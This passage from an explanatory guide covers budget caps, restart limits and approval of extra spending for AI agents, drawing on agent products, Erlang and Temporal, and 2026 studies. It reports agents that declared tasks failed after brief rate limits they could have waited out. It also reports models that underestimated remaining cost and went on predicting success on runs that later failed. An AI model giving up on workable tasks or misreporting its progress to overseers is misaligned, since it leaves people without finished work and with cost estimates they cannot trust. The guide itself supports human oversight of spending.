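left. The ledger should store each addition separately, with the name of the person who approved it. If someone simply changes $20 to $24, a later reader can't see that the task went over its original budget. Setting T back to zero is worse, because it hides the overrun and also gives the task another $20.

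### What products do at the cap

When a run's budget runs out, Docker Agent ends the run and does not offer to continue. To allow more spending, somebody has to edit the configuration file, and the stop message shows which setting to change. Docker Agent does offer to continue when an agent reaches its iteration limit. Editing a file takes more thought than clicking a button, and it leaves a record if the company keeps its configuration in Git. But anyone can avoid the edit by opening a new session, which has a fresh budget.

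When a Copilot session uses up its credits, the software blocks the next model call and asks the user what to do. The reply has fields named "additional" and "max", which suggests that the user can add credits or set a higher limit. GitHub also lets developers show this question in their own dialog. The request includes the session's limit and how much it has used, but developers have to add any information about earlier sessions or the state of the work themselves.

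When a session's budget runs out, Claude Managed Agents pauses the session and keeps its files and conversation. The platform can notify a supervising program, which can then raise the cap or leave it in place. If the cap is raised, the agent immediately resumes its interrupted turn. An operator can also remove the cap, but the session can never have one again.

The market report in Avilla's example cost $1.83 in total, about 18 times its original cap of 10 cents. Avilla set the cap low on purpose so that readers would see the pause quickly, but the example still shows what happens when a cap is far below the cost of the job. At the pause, the agent had made 11 tool calls and written nothing. The operator could abandon 12 cents' worth of research or pay more, and almost anyone would pay more. Raising the cap 10 cents at a time would have taken about 17 approvals, most of them before there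 was any report to read.

Whatever a product does when a run reaches its cap, it should clearly report the cap as the reason. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) proposes a simple test in which a developer connects the agent to a scripted model with known prices and sets a cap. The run should stop at or just after the cap and report that the cap was reached. Docker Agent reports this kind of stop as "budget exceeded", separate from errors and normal completion.

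*Harness or Model?* (2026), a comparison of the software around coding agents, shows why the reason matters. The researchers' OpenAI credits ran out partway through, and 72 runs in a row failed with the message "no credits remaining". Their software recorded all 72 as failures by the agent. A company that made this mistake could abandon a task that was going well, or pay for a more expensive model when it only needed to buy more credits.

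### Limits on the number of restarts

Software engineers were limiting automatic restarts long before AI agents existed. In Erlang, a programming language Ericsson created for telephone systems, a supervisor is a process that restarts other processes when they crash. The developer sets the maximum number of restarts allowed within a given period, by default one in five seconds. If crashes exceed that limit, the supervisor shuts down all the processes it supervises and then itself, leaving the supervisor above it to handle the failure.

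A limit on restarts per hour works well for a process that crashes as soon as it starts, but an agent may take half an hour to fail. A billing agent that failed every 30 minutes would never reach a limit of three restarts an hour, so it could run 48 times a day and cost $240. For agents, the restart count should therefore cover the whole life of the task. It also has to survive a restart of the supervisor, because a new Erlang supervisor begins with no record of earlier crashes.

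Erlang developers can also mark a process as "transient", so that its supervisor restarts it only after an abnormal exit. An orchestrator could do the same for agents by treating an exhausted budget as a normal exit. It would then restart an agent after a crash but not after its budget runs out.

Temporal, a platform for programs that may run for months, has separate time limits for a single run and for a whole chain of runs. Its programs often chain runs on purpose. When a run's event record grows too long, the run closes and starts a successor with the state it needs. The run timeout applies to each run, while the execution timeout covers the whole chain, including retries. The chain has no time limit unless the developer sets one.

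An eight-hour execution timeout would stop a chain of billing runs, however many runs it contained. It would limit the cost less tightly, since 32 runs of 15 minutes each fit into eight hours and could cost $160. The clock also keeps running while a chain waits for a person, so a request made on Friday evening could time out before anyone reads it on Monday.

*I2O2I-Nav* (Shu, Li and colleagues, 2026) limits both the attempts at each stage of a mission and the total number of actions. A simulated robot has to leave one building, travel to another, enter it and find an object. At each of these four stages, it can make an initial plan and replan three times, which gives it four attempts of up to 200 steps each. The replanning allowance resets at every stage, so these limits alone would allow 4 × 4 × 200 = 3,200 steps. A separate limit of 800 actions covers the whole mission and never resets.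 If each step is one action, a stage that uses all four attempts to the limit leaves no actions for the rest of the mission.

With new plans and a check on whether each stage was complete, the robot finished 7 of 174 full missions, compared with 2 for a simpler system using the same navigation models. In tests of single stages, success at entering a building rose from 14.5 to 51 per cent, but success at finding an object rose only from 38 to 40.5 per cent, while the average distance travelled more than doubled. The researchers added the new plans and the completion check together, so the results don't show how much the extra attempts contributed. They suggest that the same allowance can help much more with one kind of work than with another.

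The cause of a failure can also determine how many restarts an agent gets. In *EverMine* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), agents searched for patterns that predict cryptocurrency prices. A full run could recover ten times from failures involving the agent's own resources and three times from brief faults in the platform. Its limits included $10 of model use, which covered retries and any failed requests for which the model service reported usage. If each of the 13 recoveries had come with a new $10 budget, a single run could have cost $140.

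The researchers also continued six of the runs in 48 branches in total, giving each branch $3 and its own, smaller set of recoveries. They said in advance that this money was in addition to the original budgets. The branches could cost up to $144, more than the $60 allowed for the six original runs, which is a good reason to approve the budget for continuations separately.

| System | What starts again | What keeps counting |
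|---|---|---|
| Erlang supervisor | Old crashes drop out of the count after a set period | Nothing over the whole life of the program |
| Temporal | The time limit on each run | The time limit on the chain, if the developer sets one |
| Shu and colleagues | Steps in each attempt, new plans in each stage | 800 actions per mission |
| Li and colleagues | Nothing after a recovery | Money, submissions, time and recoveries |

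### How one study raised its own limit

*AgentFaultBench* (Gupta, 2026) tests how agents recover when a tool fails. Gupta planned one of its experiments as 432 runs with two models and a $60 limit, but had to recover from interruptions caused by low disk space, an overly broad stopping rule and an accounting error.

Each time, Gupta kept the earlier charges, continued only with runs that had not started, and did not retry interrupted ones. If a run had been killed or its outcome was unclear, the ledger charged the full amount reserved for it. Under a later rule, a run that closed cleanly was charged its known costs plus the maximum for any unresolved request.

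The accounting error occurred in a stage with a $15 allowance. The software that launched runs counted only the known costs of two crashed runs, while the ledger charged their full reservations, and the stage ended at $16.46. Gupta raised the allowance to $17 to cover the charge, left the original breach on record, and allowed no further runs under that allowance. The increase stayed within the existing overall limits.

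The later increase did enlarge the experiment's budget:

| Point in the experiment | Limit | Charged | Charged, with $6.45 of earlier work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 175 runs still not started | $60 | $57.81 | $64.26 |
| End, with 39 runs never started | $69.50 | $68.81 | $75.26 |

The paper discloses all of this, and few companies could reconstruct their own spending so exactly. But it is a weaker example of a limit that held. The original caps would have kept the total below $70, including the earlier $6.45. After the change, a $70 ceiling applied only to the new experiment, and the total reached $75.26. A company could make the same change without noticing if its $20 "task budget" stopped including the first day's runs. Gupta, the paper's only author, also had software and automated agents check the changes, but no independent person reviewed them.

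A later experiment in the same paper had spent $17.43 of its $18 limit when 174 of its 324 runs had not started. Gupta allocated another $24 from a larger $100 budget, and the final charge was $41.11. When the first limit covers less than half the cost of a job, someone will almost certainly request more.

The timing of a decision to restart can matter as much as the resources the restart uses. The plan for *Late but Valuable* (2026), a study of how deadlines affect the value of a model's reasoning, allowed one technical retry, but the first part of one experiment needed two. A missing software component caused one failure and a timing fault caused the other. The researchers allowed the second retry before they had any results, and disclosed it. If they had already seen a disappointing result, they would have had a motive to blame it on a technical fault. Li and colleagues guarded against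 this by setting their rules for replacement runs before looking at the results. A company can do the same by writing down, before a task begins, which failures will justify a restart.

### What a restart request should contain

When a task has used up its budget, the person who wants to continue can fill in a short form:

| Item | What a useful answer looks like |
|---|---|
| Total spent | Every run since the task began, including failed ones and those still working |
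| Cause of the stop | The recorded reason, such as a crash, an outage or an exhausted budget |
| Evidence of progress | Something that a person or program can check without asking the agent |
| What will change | A new instruction, model, tool or approach, or a reason why no change is needed |
| Expected cost to finish | An amount, and how the requester arrived at it |
| Approver | Someone other than the requester |

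The total should come from the ledger, because a requester may remember only the last run. It must also include what current runs could still spend. *Harness or Model?* began with a limit of €100 that the software checked only when a run finished. Twelve runs were still in progress when spending crossed the limit, and the bill reached €275. The researchers then had the software add up the expected cost of all current runs before starting another. The main experiment ended at €3,303.34 against a limit of €3,300.

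Software can check whether an agent is making progress. Shu and colleagues' software checks on the robot when 16 actions in a row have moved it less than half a metre but turned it at least 90 degrees, a sign that it is going round in circles. For the billing agent, a similar sign would be spending $2 without getting another test to pass. The number of files it has edited is weaker evidence, because an agent can keep editing the same ten files without getting closer to finishing.

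Someone other than the requester should approve the restart, because the requester usually wants the job finished and has often already spent hours on it. In a company with only one developer, a manager who can't read code can still compare the total with the value of the job and ask what will change.

### How well agents predict the remaining cost

Asking the agent is the easiest way to fill in the expected cost, but its answer will probably be too low. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on four kinds of work: a box-pushing puzzle, research questions, software repairs and a simulated warehouse. The study replayed complete recorded runs to the model step by step, and at each step asked it to give a range for the remaining cost or declare the task impossible. In all 20 combinations of model and task, underestimates were more common than overestimates.

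Models that were good at the work were not necessarily good at estimating its remaining cost. Claude Opus 4.7 solved the most software repairs, 71.9 per cent, but its estimated range contained the true remaining cost only 30.3 per cent of the time. GPT-5.2 solved 57.8 per cent and had the most accurate ranges, which contained the true cost 44.3 per cent of the time. The range figures cover only successful runs, so the models were often wrong even about jobs they could finish.

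They were also slow to predict failure. In runs that eventually failed, the models still predicted success more than 70 per cent of the time after using 60 per cent of the budget. They usually predicted failure only in the last fifth. A developer who asks the billing agent whether it can finish after it has spent $12 of its $20 will probably get a yes, even if it can't.

Newer models may do better, and training helps with part of the problem. Lin and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to predict whether a task was still achievable, and its accuracy rose from 25.5 to about 90 per cent. Predicting the cost was harder, and even after further training, the model's predicted ranges contained the true figure only 47 per cent of the time.

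A simple calculation gives the approver something to compare with the agent's estimate. If a task has cost C and finished d of its n parts, and the remaining parts cost the same on average, finishing will cost

C × (n − d)/d.

After one run, the migration has converted 40 of 90 files for $5, so the other 50 should cost about $6.25. In the warehouse simulation, this kind of extrapolation often predicted the remaining cost in dollars about as accurately as the models did. It fails when the agent leaves the hardest files until last, so the approver should also look at how the cost per file has changed.

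### One approval and one refusal

Suppose the billing migration has had four runs. The first converted 40 files for $5. In the second, the agent misread an error message, and the developer discarded its work, which had also cost $5. The third converted 24 files for $5, and the fourth converted another 14 for $4.70. The total is $19.70. The agent needs to reserve 60 cents for its next request, but only 30 cents are left, so the ledger rejects the request.

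The developer reports that 78 of the 90 files are done and all their tests pass. The last two runs cost $9.70, of which about $2 went on catching up, so the conversions cost about 20 cents a file. At that rate, the remaining 12 files should cost $2.43. With $1 for the next run to catch up, the total is $3.43. The developer also added a note explaining the error message so that later runs don't misread it.

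The manager approves another $4, which raises the budget to $24. The total spent stays at $19.70, so the next run can use $4.30, about a quarter more than the estimate. If the finished migration is worth $60, this is a good decision if the chance of success is above 4.30/60, or about 7 per cent. The chance is surely much higher, because most of the files are done and passing their tests.

Suppose instead that each of the four runs began from the original code and stopped at the same error in the refunds database. The company has spent $20 and has no working files. In its last message, the agent estimates that it needs another $2. The developer asks for $5 for one more attempt and plans no changes.

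The manager should refuse. Under the earlier assumption that half of such tasks are impossible and the rest have a 20 per cent chance per attempt, four failures leave a 5.8 per cent chance that the next run succeeds. For a $60 job, that chance is worth $3.49, less than the $5 the run would cost. The agent's estimate of $2 adds little, because models often underestimate.

A refusal needn't end the task. The developer might read the error message and find that the agent never had permission to change one of the database tables. Granting that permission would change the problem, so the failures of the last four runs would be weak evidence about whether the next one would succeed. The developer can then make a new request that lists the permission under "what will change".

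### Delay, abandoned work and routine approval

An agent that stops at seven in the evening may wait 14 hours for a manager to decide on a $4 request, and if the delay holds up a product launch, it could cost far more than the agent. The company can shorten the wait by having the software send the request when spending on the task reaches $15, so that the manager can decide while the agent uses the last $5.

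A supervising program could also approve small extensions by fixed rules. For example, it might allow one $2 extension per task if the tests are passing, which raises the maximum from $20 to $22. If it could approve another $2 whenever the money ran out, total spending would have no limit, just as with a retry loop.

The rules may also cause people to abandon good work. In *Harness or Model?*, 22 of the 81 runs that reached their limit passed their tests anyway. Those 22 needed no extra money, so the company should test the existing work before it approves or refuses more. The figure doesn't show how many of the other 59 would have passed with a larger budget.

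Telling an agent when to give up can also do harm. Gupta gave some agents detailed advice, which listed the unfinished steps and told them to report the task as incomplete if a step remained blocked. Others received a neutral message offering another turn. GPT-4o mini succeeded in 57.4 per cent of runs with the detailed advice and 65.7 per cent with the neutral message. In 20 matched pairs, only the agent with the neutral message succeeded, and the obstacle in all 20 was a rate limit lasting one or five seconds. The agents with the detailed advice reported failure when they could have waited and tried again. Another part of the advice may have caused this, but a company that tells its agents to stop when blocked should explain that a short delay doesn't count as being blocked.

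Lin and colleagues measured what happens when software ends a run as soon as the model declares the task impossible. This saved between 28 and 64 per cent of the tokens in runs that would have failed, but lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. If half of the company's $5 runs fail and each success is worth $60, stopping early would save an average of $0.70 to $1.60 per run but lose $0.96 to $2.52 in successes. At that value, the software should ask a person to decide instead of ending the task when the agent declares it impossible. For a job worth $5, stopping at once would usually be better.

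Routine approval is harder to prevent. If the manager approves every request, the form only delays spending, and the $20 budget no longer limits it. Routine approval is most likely when budgets are too small, because most requests are then reasonable and the manager stops reading them.

The company can avoid some of this by basing budgets on its own records. Suppose ten earlier migrations cost $11, $12, $12, $13, $14, $15, $16, $18, $19 and $31. A $15 budget would have led to four requests, while a $20 budget would have led to only one, for the $31 migration, which most needed a closer look.

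The company should also check whether each approved task finished within the extra amount. If nine out of ten did, the manager is judging well and the original budgets are probably too low. If only three did, the manager is approving money for work that doesn't get finished, and should ask for better evidence of progress before agreeing again.
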